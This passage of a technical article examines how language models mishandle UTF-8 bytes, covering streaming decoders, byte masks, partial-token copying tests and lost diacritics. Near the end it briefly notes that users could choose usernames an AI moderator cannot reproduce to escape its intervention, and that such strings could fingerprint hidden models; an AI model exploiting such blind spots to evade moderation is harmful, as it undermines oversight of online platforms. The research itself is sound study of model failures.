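Only the third case is a model error. In the second, Firefox drops the unfinished character, so a copy can lose its last character without a � appearing.

Buffering also works only if a single program handles the whole stream. Firestone and colleagues cut the *Rigveda* line after its fifth token and ran the procedure on each part separately. The first part came out as अग. The vowel-silencing sign and the first two bytes of न were still in the buffer at that point, and the second part began with the last byte of न, which is not a valid character by itself. Joining the two texts did not restore the missing characters. A program that needs to pause and resume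 should therefore store the tokens or the raw bytes and decode them only once it has them all.

A � can also be part of the original text, for example when a user asks a model to copy a damaged document exactly. The symbol is a valid character with its own bytes, EF BF BD. The rule in step 3 can't distinguish a correctly copied � from an unfinished character, so the program holds the symbol back until more text follows. If it is the last character of the output, the procedure never sends it, so the server needs a separate step to release what remains in the buffer.

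Streaming bugs can sometimes duplicate characters instead of producing a �. The byte-level model that Zhang and colleagues made from Qwen3.8 needs three steps to generate each Chinese character. Users sometimes saw a doubled character, as in 感感文件, because the serving software had miscounted characters and sent some text twice. This looked like the model repeating itself, but the same requests produced no doubled characters without streaming.

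Software that receives the stream can also decode it incorrectly, even if the server handles it correctly. Skovoroda (2025), in *Incorrect handling of invalid UTF-8 in streaming decoder*, reported such a bug in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. WebKit correctly decoded the bytes F0 C3 80 2A as �À* when it processed them together, but when the first byte arrived separately, it produced �À� and lost the asterisk. The same web page could therefore show different text depending on how the network divided it up. The example begins with an invalid byte, so it doesn't show that the bug could damage a correct copy, but the bug could add a second error after an existing one. WebKit's developers fixed it on the day of the report.

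### UTF-8 as a state machine

Buffering fixes the display, but it cannot stop a model from generating an invalid byte. To prevent that, the software has to determine which bytes are valid at that point and exclude the rest before it picks the next token.

A very simple program can work this out, because the rules of UTF-8 require almost no memory. The program only has to keep track of how many continuation bytes are missing and whether the lead byte puts a special limit on the next one. Computer scientists call such a program a finite-state machine: it is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each byte moves it to another. The Unicode Consortium's list of valid byte sequences gives these states:

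| Current state | Legal next bytes | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| At a character boundary | 00 to 7F | at a character boundary |
| At a character boundary | C2 to F4 | the state for that lead byte |
| One byte missing (after C2 to DF) | 80 to BF | at a character boundary |
| Two bytes missing (after E1 to EC, EE or EF) | 80 to BF | one byte missing |
| Three bytes missing (after F1 to F3) | 80 to BF | two bytes missing |
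| After E0 | A0 to BF | one byte missing |
| After ED | 80 to 9F | one byte missing |
| After F0 | 90 to BF | two bytes missing |
| After F4 | 80 to 8F | two bytes missing |

Any other byte leads to an error state. The limits after E0 and F0 exclude code points that have a shorter encoding. The limit after ED excludes a range that Unicode reserves for UTF-16, and the limit after F4 excludes numbers above U+10FFFF, the last code point. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a paper on valid output from models that use byte tokens, draws the machine with eight states, including the error state, and treats these limits as conditions on the moves between states.

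For अ, the machine starts at a character boundary. E0 moves it to the state "after E0". A4 lies between A0 and BF, so one byte remains. The last byte, 85, returns the machine to a character boundary. If a space follows A4 instead, the machine enters the error state.

### Masking illegal bytes

To use the machine as a mask, the software runs it over the bytes of every token in the vocabulary, starting from the current state. If a token would lead to the error state, the software sets its score to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. A token can contain several bytes, such as E0 A5 8D E0 A4, which is legal at a character boundary and ends one byte short of a complete character. After E0 A4, the mask allows 85 and A8 but blocks a space or another E0 A4. It must also block the token that ends the output, or the model could stop halfway through a letter.

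Suppose a model copying अ has written E0 A4, and the next token has these probabilities:

| Next token | Result | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | अ (correct) | 90% | 93.75% |
| 86 | आ (valid but wrong) | 6% | 6.25% |
| space | � and a space | 4% | 0% |

The mask removes the space and scales up the remaining probabilities in proportion. Most of the lost 4% goes to the correct letter here, because it already had a much higher probability, but the wrong letter also becomes slightly more likely.

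Some programs apply much stricter masks, which force a model to follow a grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language. These masks can cause failures if they work with characters instead of bytes. For example, the symbol ∀ ("for all"), common in mathematical code, has the bytes E2 88 80, which a tokenizer may split into E2 88 and 80. A mask that checks only whole characters can't interpret E2 88, because those bytes are only part of a character. Firestone and colleagues found problems of this kind in two of these programs, Synchromesh and SynCode.

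Rewriting SynCode's state machines to read bytes cut crashes from 100% to 0% in an emoji test on 100 tweets, which is strong evidence that the old mask caused the crashes. Accuracy rose from 0% to 62%, but the old version scored 0% only because it crashed before the model could answer. The prompt offered three emoji to choose from, so random guessing would score about 33%.

### A mask that lagged behind

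A mask on output bytes works only if it has correct information about the current state. Zhang and colleagues found this while building the byte-level model described in their November 2026 paper. They added a mask that allowed only continuation bytes after a lead byte and blocked continuation bytes at a character boundary. With the mask on, the model's Chinese output was almost entirely � symbols.

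The cause was a speed optimization called overlap scheduling, in which the serving software prepares one step before it has finished processing the last. As a result, the mask worked from output that was one token out of date. The failure developed as follows:

1. The output is at a character boundary, and the model correctly writes the lead byte of a Chinese character.
2. The mask has not yet received that byte, so it still applies the rule for a character boundary. It blocks every continuation byte, including the right one, and the model writes a second lead byte.
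3. The mask now receives the first lead byte and requires a continuation byte, which the model writes.

The output turned into repeated groups of two lead bytes and one continuation byte, none of which forms a Chinese character. Zhang and colleagues compared three settings on the same Chinese prompt:

| Mask | Overlap scheduling | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | almost all �, with no complete Chinese character |
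| off | not stated | occasional invalid bytes |
| on | off | entirely valid |

The safeguard against invalid bytes thus produced far more of them than the model did without it. Zhang and colleagues had first concluded that the model had not learned to encode Chinese, and they rechecked all their earlier scores after finding the bug. The comparison used one prompt on an early version of the model, so it doesn't provide an error rate, but the difference between the settings is large enough to identify the cause.

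### Valid text can still be wrong

A mask that works properly guarantees valid UTF-8 unless a length limit cuts the output off. It doesn't guarantee a correct copy, because it enforces the rules of the encoding without comparing the output with the source. After E0 A4, for example, it allows all 64 continuation bytes, and 63 of them produce a different Devanagari letter or mark from the one in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that masking cannot fix such errors.

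A mask that allows only legal bytes can also make a copying error harder to find. The model has to complete the letter with some legal byte, and if the right one has a low probability, it will probably produce a wrong letter that looks like ordinary text. A model that fails to complete a letter without the mask may leave a �, which a reader or a simple search can catch.

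## Valid output with the wrong character

A model can produce valid UTF-8 and still write the wrong character. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon and colleagues measured validity and accuracy separately. For characters that had occurred in training, their small model scored above 95% on a lenient measure of validity. When a sentence called for a particular character, the model produced the right one only 60.30% of the time. The complete character was never in the prompt, so the model had to recall it, which makes the result weaker evidence about copying than it may seem.

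### Starting in the middle of a character

Moon and colleagues trained a transformer with 355 million parameters on 80 billion tokens of web text. Chinese, Japanese and Korean each made up about 30% of the tokens, and English the remaining 10%. The tokenizer used byte fallback and had a vocabulary of only 8,000 tokens, so single-byte tokens were unusually common in the training data. They made up 56.1% of the tokens in Chinese text, 11.1% in Japanese and 8.3% in Korean. The team then evaluated 420 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

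Each test gave the model the first byte or bytes of a character missing from its vocabulary and let it continue. In the context-free test, those bytes were the whole prompt. In the context-guided test, they followed the text that came before the character in a sentence written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For 中 (E4 B8 AD), for example, the prompt ended with E4 or E4 B8.

Partial-credit validity gives a model credit for a character it has started correctly but not finished:

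partial-credit validity = (*c* + *p* × *u*) / *n*

Here *n* is the total number of bytes, *c* is the number in complete characters, *u* is the number in an unfinished character at the end, and *p* is the fraction of that character already written. Strict validity is all or nothing: the bytes must be valid UTF-8 and end at a character boundary. Term match requires the model's next bytes to complete exactly the intended character. If the target is 中, the measures work out as follows:

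| Bytes so far | Text | Partial-credit validity | Strict validity | Term match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 B8 | unfinished | 67% | no | not yet |
| E4 B8 AD | 中 | 100% | yes | yes |
| E4 B8 AD E4 | 中 and an unfinished character | 83% | no | yes |
| E4 B8 BA | 为 | 100% | yes | no |

The last row shows a valid but wrong character. In the third row, the model wrote 中 correctly, but the output fails strict validity because it stopped just after beginning another character. A low strict score can therefore result from where the test stopped, even if the model made no mistake.

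### Validity during training

Perplexity is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the context-free test, perplexity settled after 380 training steps (2.1 billion tokens), while partial-credit validity took 740 steps (4.2 billion). A developer who tracked only perplexity could miss that a model still had trouble with bytes.

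Both measures settled within the first 6% of training, so the lag was short compared with the whole run. It also depended on the test. In the context-guided version, validity settled before perplexity. Moon and colleagues add that common tokens dominate perplexity, so part of the lag may be just because models learn anything rare more slowly.

A character's frequency in the training text made little difference. In the full text of *Beyond Perplexity*, partial-credit validity at the end of training was 96.21% for common characters, 95.57% for less common ones and 95.26% for rare ones. The paper's abstract on the ICML conference website gives the opposite order, with rare characters highest.

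Characters that never occurred in training scored lower, at 86.97%, but nearly all of them take four bytes, while the characters in the other groups take three. To separate the effects of novelty and length, Moon and colleagues assembled 139 three-byte Chinese characters that were also new to the model. In this comparison, every group of three-byte characters scored between 87.8% and 89.4%, whether common, rare or new. The new four-byte characters scored 84.0%, so length mattered more than frequency.

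The gap was much larger when the model received only the first byte of a new character. Validity was 48.2% for three-byte characters and 0% for four-byte ones. In all 43 four-byte samples, the model wrote the same emoji, 💕 (F0 9F 92 95), which was the only four-byte character in its training data. Moon and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the structure of four-byte characters from this one example and could only repeat it.

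This evidence is weaker than 43 independent samples would be. The new four-byte characters came from a block of rare Chinese characters that all begin with F0, so the 43 prompts were identical. The paper's other tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. If this one does too, the 43 outputs must also be identical and amount to a single observation. The output 💕 is not a wrong answer either, because F0 without any context does not specify a character. The 0% score is also puzzling, since the bytes of 💕, F0 9F 92 95, are valid UTF-8.

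### When the correct bytes were more probable

The context-guided test did have a correct answer, and the model found it in 60.30% of cases by the end of training. When it failed, it often wrote a valid character with a similar shape or a related meaning. Some of those characters may have been reasonable answers, since no human checked whether the opening of each sentence was enough to identify the target. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown.

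To find out why the model failed, Moon and colleagues compared the probability of the correct bytes with that of the bytes it actually wrote:

Δ = log p(correct bytes) − log p(bytes written)

If Δ is positive, the model gave the correct sequence a higher probability but wrote something else. This can happen because greedy decoding chooses one byte at a time and never compares complete characters. Suppose the target is the Japanese character ヶ (E3 83 B6), the prompt ends in E3, and the model assigns these invented probabilities:

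| Character | Second byte | Third byte | Whole character |
|---|---|---|---|
| ヶ (correct) | 83: 35% | B6: 60% | 21% |
| 々 (wrong) | 80: 45% | 85: 20% | 9% |

Greedy decoding writes 80 because 45% is more than 35%. The model can then no longer produce ヶ, even though ヶ was more than twice as likely as 々.

Moon and colleagues found 51 failures with a positive Δ. The wrong byte was a legal continuation byte in every one of them, so a mask that enforces UTF-8 would not have blocked it. For three lead bytes, the model wrote the same byte each time:

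| Lead byte | Next byte written | Cases | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 80 | 8 of 8 | East Asian punctuation and symbols |
| EC | 97 | 4 of 4 | common Korean syllables |
| F0 | 9F | 3 of 3 | emoji |

Moon and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model had learned which byte most often follows each lead byte and wrote that byte regardless of the target character.

The paper extends this explanation to all 51 failures, but the table covers only 15. The 51 outputs contain 25 different bytes, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters use only about a dozen lead bytes, so a fixed continuation for each lead byte cannot explain all the failures. In some of them, the same lead byte must have led to different outputs, or the error must have come later in the character.

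Δ can also be positive simply because the model wrote more tokens than the correct answer contains. Δ uses the sum of the token log-probabilities in each sequence, and every extra token lowers that sum, so the longer output looks less probable.

Moon and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that beam search might recover some of the correct characters without further training. Beam search keeps several possible outputs and compares their total probabilities, so in the invented example it could keep ヶ as a candidate where greedy decoding rules it out.

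### What the test can show about copying

The complete target was not in the prompt, so the model's tendency to write 80 after E3 is a failure of recall. The same model might copy ヶ correctly from a prompt that contained it.

The collapse suggests that when attention provides only a weak signal about the next byte, the model might fall back on patterns it learned in training and replace the source character with a common one that shares its first byte or bytes. A copying test could confirm this by checking whether wrong characters tend to be more common than the ones they replace.

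### Ten larger models

Moon and colleagues ran the same tests on ten open models with one to nine billion parameters. The table lists each model's scores, its approximate vocabulary size, and the tokenizer type that Firestone and colleagues assigned to its family.

| Model | Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Strict validity | Term match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues' model | byte fallback | 8,000 | 39.8% | 47.8% |
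| Llama 2 7B | byte fallback | 32,000 | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Mistral 7B | byte fallback | 32,000 | 49.9% | 23.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | byte-level | 100,000 | 33.5% | 7.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | byte-level | 100,000 | 28.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | byte-level | 128,000 | 38.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | byte-level | 128,000 | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | byte-level | 248,000 | 87.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | byte-level | 248,000 | 89.8% | 0.5% |
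| Gemma 3 1B | byte fallback | 262,000 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | byte fallback | 262,000 | 35.7% | 0.0% |

These figures are averages over prompts with different numbers of bytes, which may be why the small model scores 47.8% here instead of 60.30%. It still did better than every larger model. Qwen3.5 9B nearly always wrote valid UTF-8 but almost never the intended character.

*Beyond Perplexity* attributes the differences in term match mainly to tokenizer design, reporting that byte-fallback models with small vocabularies do better than GPT-2-style models with large ones. But it classifies Gemma 3 as GPT-2-style and Llama 3.2 as byte-fallback, while Firestone and colleagues classify both families the opposite way. Gemma 3 encodes the multiocular O (ꙮ) as three single-byte tokens, which confirms that it uses byte fallback. With the groups corrected, byte-fallback models have both the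 highest and the lowest scores, so the type of tokenizer does not explain the results.

The misclassification may also have affected Gemma's scores. The paper's appendix wrongly states that Gemma 3 has no dedicated byte tokens. If the test software relied on that assumption, it may have given Gemma the wrong input.

Vocabulary size fits the results much better, because term match falls almost steadily as the vocabulary grows. Moon and colleagues attribute this to practice, since a model with a small vocabulary has to write many characters as bytes during training.

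In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide figures for testing this. They examined the vocabulary that Qwen3.5 9B shares with Qwen3.8 and counted the single-byte tokens that come from split characters. In Chinese web text, these made up only 0.44% of tokens, compared with 56.1% for Moon and colleagues' model, which suggests that Qwen had very little practice with them.

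But Qwen's training set was far larger. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has not disclosed its size for the newest models. If it was 36 trillion tokens, as for Qwen3, Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply it contained 52 to 97 billion of these byte tokens across all languages. Moon and colleagues' model was trained on about 18 billion, assuming its overall share of 22.7% held for the whole run.

The embeddings of Qwen3.5 9B also indicate that its byte tokens received plenty of training. Training changes the length of a token's embedding vector, so a token that never occurs keeps roughly its starting length. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the tokens for bytes 80 to FF, only those for the 13 byte values that never occur in UTF-8 had kept roughly their starting length.

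Qwen may therefore have had more training on byte tokens than the small model, but from different characters. In Chinese text, 82% to 86% of the splits that Zhang and colleagues found came from rare characters in the main Chinese block. A common character such as 中 has its own token, so the tokenizer never splits it into bytes in normal training text. After E4 B8 alone, the model should favour a rare character that the tokenizer does split, and give 中 almost no probability. A term match of 0.5% could then mean that Qwen had learned well which characters its tokenizer splits.

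Starting in the middle of a character is unnatural for a model with a large vocabulary. Such a model can copy 中 from a prompt as one token, so it never has to continue from the character's first two bytes, E4 B8. A fairer comparison would use only characters that each model's own tokenizer splits.

### Errors introduced by sampling

A model can also write the wrong character even when it gives the correct byte the highest probability, because random sampling occasionally picks an unlikely byte. Zhang and colleagues saw this while converting Qwen models to write one byte at a time. In some sampled text, a multiplication sign became a geometric shape and a superscript became a currency symbol.

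Each wrong symbol reportedly had the same lead byte as the right one. This is possible for the superscript, since ² (C2 B2) and £ (C2 A3) differ only in their last byte. In the other example, the original symbol cannot have been the ordinary multiplication sign × (C3 97), because no geometric shape begins with C3. It may have been a similar cross such as ✕ (E2 9C 95), which has the same lead byte as ■ (E2 96 A0).

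A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. The software divides every token's score *z* by the temperature *T* before it applies softmax:

p(token *t*) = exp(*z*ₜ / *T*) / Σᵤ exp(*z*ᵤ / *T*)

Suppose the right byte has a probability of 99% and a wrong one has 1%. A temperature of 0.7 lowers the chance of choosing the wrong byte to about 0.14%, and greedy decoding lowers it to zero. With greedy decoding, one of Zhang and colleagues' byte models copied thousands of Chinese characters almost without error.

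But greedy decoding made some of their other byte models more likely to get stuck. In a test of 198 science questions, one such model ran to the length limit on 34 without giving an answer. Sampling reduced the number to 24. The best setting for exact copying can therefore be worse for longer answers.

Random sampling probably caused the byte models' symbol errors, but it might have produced the right character in the failures that Moon and colleagues diagnosed, where greedy decoding chose the wrong byte because it had the highest probability at that step. Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for the symbols and do not say whether the model was copying them, so their examples show how such an error can arise but not how often it would affect a copy.

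### The seahorse emoji

A model sometimes writes the wrong character because the right one does not exist. In 2025, chatbots including GPT-5 and Claude wrongly claimed that there was a seahorse emoji. When asked to produce it, some wrote one wrong emoji after another. A proposal to add a seahorse emoji to Unicode failed in 2018. *Long time no sea* (2026) reports a seahorse in an older set of pictograms, but that symbol has no Unicode code point, so a model cannot write it as text.

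Theia Vogel (2025), in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, suggests two possible reasons why models respond as if a seahorse emoji existed. The training data may contain claims from the many people who wrongly remember one, or models may generalize from the many other sea animals that do have emoji.

Vogel investigated the repeated wrong answers with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to the vectors in earlier layers. This shows which token would be most likely if the calculation stopped at each layer. Brian Huang's explanation, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, is that the model writes an existing emoji by building an internal vector that closely matches the emoji's output token or tokens. For a seahorse, it builds a vector that combines "seahorse" and "emoji", but no token matches that combination. The output step still has to assign probabilities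 to existing tokens, so related emoji such as a fish or a horse can rank highest.

The bytes of these emoji are very similar. The fish 🐟 is F0 9F 90 9F, the tropical fish 🐠 is F0 9F 90 A0 and the horse 🐴 is F0 9F 90 B4. A model that has written F0 9F 90 can finish with any of the 64 continuation bytes, but none of them produces a seahorse. Beam search cannot help, because no correct sequence exists. The accurate response is to say in words that Unicode has no seahorse emoji.

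## Copying tests with unfamiliar pairs of partial tokens

A model that fails to recall a character may still be able to copy it from the prompt. Jang and colleagues tested copying directly, using strings built from pairs of partial tokens that rarely or never occur side by side. Each model was unable to repeat between 33% and 77% of the strings with any of four prompts. Models failed far less often on strings made of whole tokens with similar amounts of training.

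### Two tokens that share a character

One of the test strings is サーミ能. It joins サーミ, the Japanese name of the Sámi people, to 能, a character meaning "ability", and is not an ordinary word. It has twelve bytes:

| Character | Bytes | Where the bytes go |
|---|---|---|
| サ | E3 82 B5 | first token |
| ー | E3 83 BC | first token |
| ミ | E3 83 9F | E3 83 in the first token, 9F in the second |
| 能 | E8 83 BD | second token |

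The tokenizer cuts the string inside ミ. One token holds サー and the bytes E3 83, and the other holds the byte 9F and 能.

Each token appears in common words. The first, サー followed by the bytes E3 83, begins サービス ("service"), because the letter ビ is E3 83 93. The second, the byte 9F followed by 能, ends 功能, a Chinese word for "function", because 功 is E5 8A 9F. The tokenizer probably learned the two tokens from words like these, but the tokens don't appear side by side in them, so a model can't learn the pair from these words.

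Jang and colleagues call such a string an improbable bigram, a bigram being a pair of neighbouring tokens. They built the strings in four steps:

1. For each partial token, count the bytes missing at its end or left over at its start.
2. Join tokens that fit together. サー with E3 83 lacks one byte, and 9F with 能 has one to spare.
3. Decode the pair into text and tokenize that text again. Keep the pair only if the same two tokens come back, since otherwise the tokenizer would never produce it.
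4. Keep only strings that mix scripts, on the assumption that these are very unlikely to occur in training data.

Before the last step, the number of possible pairs ranged from 36,000 for Exaone 3.0, a model from the Korean company LG, to almost 1.5 million for Command-R.

### The repetition test

Poorly trained tokens are known to cause copying failures, so Jang and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how well trained each token in a model's vocabulary was, and discarded the lower-ranked half. From the rest, they built up to 100 strings per model, but only 71 for Mistral-Nemo.

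Each string was placed in four prompts. One was an instruction to repeat the string exactly, and another was a question about its meaning. In a third, the user mentioned having heard about the string and asked whether the model knew what it meant. The last contained a short Python program with a list of usernames, including the string, and a request for the program's output. The models always generated the most probable token.

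A string counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four answers, so the failure rate on any single prompt, including the plain request to repeat the string, is at least as high as the combined rate. The combined rate does not distinguish ill-formed output from valid but wrong characters.

Each string had a control in which whole tokens replaced the two partial ones. The replacements ranked just below the originals, so they appeared to be slightly less trained. The last column of the table gives the results of a further test, in which the original strings were encoded as different tokens.

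| Model | Strings | Failures, partial tokens | Failures, whole-token controls | Failures, original strings cut between characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 100 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71 | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 100 | 49% | 8% | 55% |

Every model did much worse on the partial tokens than on the controls. Exaone also failed on a fifth of its controls, so some of its failures must have another cause.

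### The same text in different tokens

A whole-token control contains different text from the string it is paired with, and the text itself might make a string hard to copy. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the text the same and changed only the tokens. They cut サーミ能 into サー, ミ and 能, tokenized each part separately, and joined the results, so that no token crossed a character boundary any longer.

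With this version, failures fell sharply in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-Nemo, and by about a third in Exaone. Jang and colleagues report a 90% reduction for Llama 3.1 in the abstract of the version they presented at EMNLP in 2025. The text should have been harder to copy in this form, because it has more tokens and the models had not trained on such sequences, which the tokenizer never produces. Token count alone therefore cannot explain the original failures.

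The improvement in copying is an exception, because unusual tokenization normally makes models perform worse. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, gave three models the same questions split into tokens at random. Over 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% of its normal performance, and 79.4% when every character was a separate token. The loss is larger in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that the same model's scores fell by an average of 24% with random tokenization and 41% with single characters.

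That trend has exceptions. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 counted letters more accurately when each letter was its own token, scoring 73.5% instead of 66.5%. Finer tokens might also make characters easier to copy, whether or not the original tokens were partial. But Llama 3.1 passed every whole-token control, so it usually copied text well without finer tokens.

Splitting text between characters does not always remove partial tokens. Jang and colleagues give the example of ट能, a Devanagari letter followed by a Chinese character. Qwen2.5's tokenizer normally splits it into two tokens, the first containing E0 A4 and the second joining 9F to 能. When asked what the string meant, the model wrote �능, with � in place of the Devanagari letter and a Korean syllable in place of the Chinese character. When the string was instead split into E0 A4, 9F and 能, the model repeated it correctly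 and identified ट as a Devanagari consonant. This split still divides ट into two partial tokens, but the tokenizer always uses those two for ट on its own. This is only one example, but it suggests that the unfamiliar pairing caused the error and that the model can handle partial tokens in familiar combinations.

### Why Command-R did not improve

Command-R failed to copy 49 of its 100 strings with the normal tokens and 55 with the alternative ones. The strings were unusually uniform, as all of them contained Hebrew letters and 81 combined Hebrew with Korean. Those 81 were harder to copy with the alternative tokens.

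To test whether this combination was the cause, Jang and colleagues built 38 Hebrew-Korean strings for Llama 3.1. The model failed on 32 with the normal tokens and on 20 with the alternative ones. The change helped Llama with the same two scripts, so the scripts alone do not explain Command-R's result. Jang and colleagues suggest that Command-R's much larger vocabulary may have affected how well its tokens were trained, but they did not test this.

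The extra test also shows that a string can be hard to copy even when it is cut between characters. Llama still failed on 53% of the Hebrew-Korean strings, compared with 5% of those in its main set. Weak training is a plausible reason, because no token in the better-trained half of its vocabulary contains a Hebrew letter.

### Are unfamiliar neighbours the cause?

Jang and colleagues propose that partial tokens depend too heavily on the tokens next to them. A partial token can appear only beside tokens that complete its character, so a model sees it with a limited set of neighbours. Its stray bytes are also ambiguous on their own. The byte 9F, for example, can complete 功, ミ or ट, depending on the bytes before it. A model that has learned to interpret the token made up of 9F and 能 mainly after the opening bytes of Chinese characters may misread it after the token made up of サー and E3 83.

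This is an inference from the models' answers, since the experiment did not examine their internal calculations. Two other explanations are also possible.

One alternative explanation is that models have trouble with strange mixtures of scripts. The whole-token controls cannot rule this out, because they didn't have to mix scripts. The retokenized strings are better evidence because they contain the same mixture. Retokenizing cut Mistral-Nemo's failure rate from 73% to 1%, so the mixture by itself caused almost no trouble in that model. In Exaone, half the retokenized strings still failed, and the mixture may well have contributed. Mixed scripts are also an imperfect sign of unfamiliar text. サーミ能 passes the rule because katakana and Chinese characters count as separate scripts, but Japanese writers routinely combine them.

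The whole-token controls are better evidence against the other explanation, too little training, because they had similar positions in the ranking and rarely failed. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the ranking reflects how often tokens occurred in training. Land and Bartolo, who developed the measures behind the ranking, found that these correlated strongly with token frequency in the training data of OLMo v1.7, an open model, across the whole frequency range. But Zhang and colleagues found that in three of four newer models, the length of a token's embedding grows with its frequency only up to a point and then shrinks. Two tokens with equally long embeddings can therefore differ greatly in how often they occurred.

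"Well trained" is also relative. The upper half of Command-R's vocabulary contains about 127,000 tokens, nearly as many as Llama 3.1's entire vocabulary, and may include fairly rare ones. Some of the partial tokens may therefore have had less training than their controls, but this difference would have to be large and consistent to produce results such as 48% against 0%.

A token can also appear often in training but with little variety. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is true of Qwen3.8's tokens for single bytes of split characters. Its tokenizer splits mostly rare characters, so the embeddings of these tokens mainly reflect that use. This argument fits the idea that such tokens depend on familiar neighbours, but Zhang and colleagues did not test unfamiliar pairs.

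A more direct test would pair each partial token with both a familiar and an unfamiliar partner. For example, the token containing サー and the bytes E3 83 could come before the rest of サービス in one prompt and before the token containing the byte 9F and 能 in another. If the model copied only the familiar pair correctly, neither the first token's overall training nor the fact that it is partial could explain the difference.

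### Partial tokens and glitch tokens

These failures resemble an older problem with "glitch tokens", which are vocabulary entries that make a model behave strangely, usually because they hardly occurred in its training data. A token can be this rare because developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another.

A well-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. In 2024 tests, Land and Bartolo confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, but not in GPT-2 itself. Both models have the same token, so the difference must come from their training.

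Land and Bartolo looked for under-trained tokens by first selecting the 2% of each vocabulary with the weakest signs of training. They then tested these tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Between 0.1% and 1% of a typical vocabulary met this standard.

They left partial tokens out of both steps because a token that cannot be decoded as text is unsuitable for an automatically written prompt. Their counts therefore do not measure how well models copy partial tokens. Jang and colleagues used the same measures instead to exclude under-trained tokens from their strings.

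The two problems also need different remedies. Training on more text that contains a glitch token should help the model use it. If a partial token already occurs often, more of the same text would add few examples of it next to unfamiliar tokens. Jang and colleagues recommend keeping partial tokens out of the vocabulary from the start, for example by forbidding merges across character boundaries.

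### How rare these strings are

Jang and colleagues selected the test strings because they were improbable, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary text. Mistral-Nemo's vocabulary allows about 135,000 pairs of partial tokens, but the experiment used only 71, presumably because no others met the conditions on training and scripts.

The frequency of such pairs in real text is unknown. Zhang and colleagues estimate that single-byte pieces of split characters make up 0.15% to 0.27% of the tokens in a typical mixture of training text for Qwen3.8. The share is 1.3% in Korean web text and 45% in Amharic. These figures cannot be converted into a rate of unfamiliar pairs, because most of the pieces presumably stand next to their usual partners and the estimate excludes longer partial tokens such as サー with E3 83.

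Unfamiliar pairs of partial tokens are likely to appear in usernames, because people invent them freely and may mix scripts for effect. Jang and colleagues warn that someone could pick a username that an AI moderator cannot write in order to avoid its intervention. They also mention variable names and database entries, where a single wrong character can damage the data. Each vocabulary produces its own set of difficult strings, so the failures could also help identify the model behind an anonymous service.

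### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the pair test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer work, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. The models had to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8 27B failed to repeat 16,884 tokens, or 6.8% of its vocabulary, and Llama 3.1 8B failed on 9.1%.

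Tang and colleagues then replaced each failing token in the input with other tokens that spell the same bytes, choosing whichever replacement worked best in a series of trials. This repaired 85% of the failing tokens on average, or 82% when only repetition counted. In a separate test of exact copying with 2,000 failing tokens per model, average accuracy across five models rose from 39.5% to 65.7%. Copying failures that depend on tokenization therefore still occur.

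The repairs worked because Tang and colleagues chose each replacement carefully. When they instead deleted the merges behind all the failing tokens, 6.5% of the tokens that Qwen3.8 had handled well began to fail. One was *Infrastructure*, which the tokenizer now split into three pieces. When they chose replacements without considering how well adjacent pieces worked together, the repair rate for Qwen3.8 dropped from 87.5% to 81.7%.

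These results do not show whether newer models fail on unfamiliar pairs of partial tokens. Tang and colleagues tested tokens one at a time and give no separate figures for partial ones. If only part of a token could be decoded, the target was just that part. For a token made of サー and the bytes E3 83, the model would have had to repeat only サー, without the incomplete character that causes the difficulty.

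The pair test would also need new strings for each tokenizer. Qwen3.8 has a byte-level vocabulary, so it can contain pairs like those in Qwen2.5, but its larger vocabulary may split the old strings in different places. If Gemma 4 still uses byte fallback, as Gemma 3 did, a string like サーミ能 cannot produce the same kind of pair, because no token combines a whole character with part of another.

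## Lost diacritics, changed emoji and altered names

A copy can lose part of a character and still be valid text, because many graphemes consist of several complete code points. Encoding checks don't catch the loss, and if the grapheme was part of a name, the copy may refer to someone else.

### Losing a whole code point

Yoruba, a language widely spoken in Nigeria, writes some letters with a dot below, a tone mark above, or both, as in ọ̀. Unicode has a code point for ọ but not for ọ̀, so the tone mark has to be a separate combining character, which adds two bytes.

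| Copy of ọ̀ | Bytes | Valid UTF-8? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ọ̀ | E1 BB 8D CC 80 | yes | nothing |
| ọ | E1 BB 8D | yes | the tone is missing |
| ọ́ | E1 BB 8D CC 81 | yes | the tone is high instead of low |
| o | 6F | yes | the dot and the tone are missing |
| ọ� | E1 BB 8D CC | no | the tone mark is incomplete |

A validity check or a UTF-8 mask would catch only the last error, because the other wrong copies consist of complete code points.

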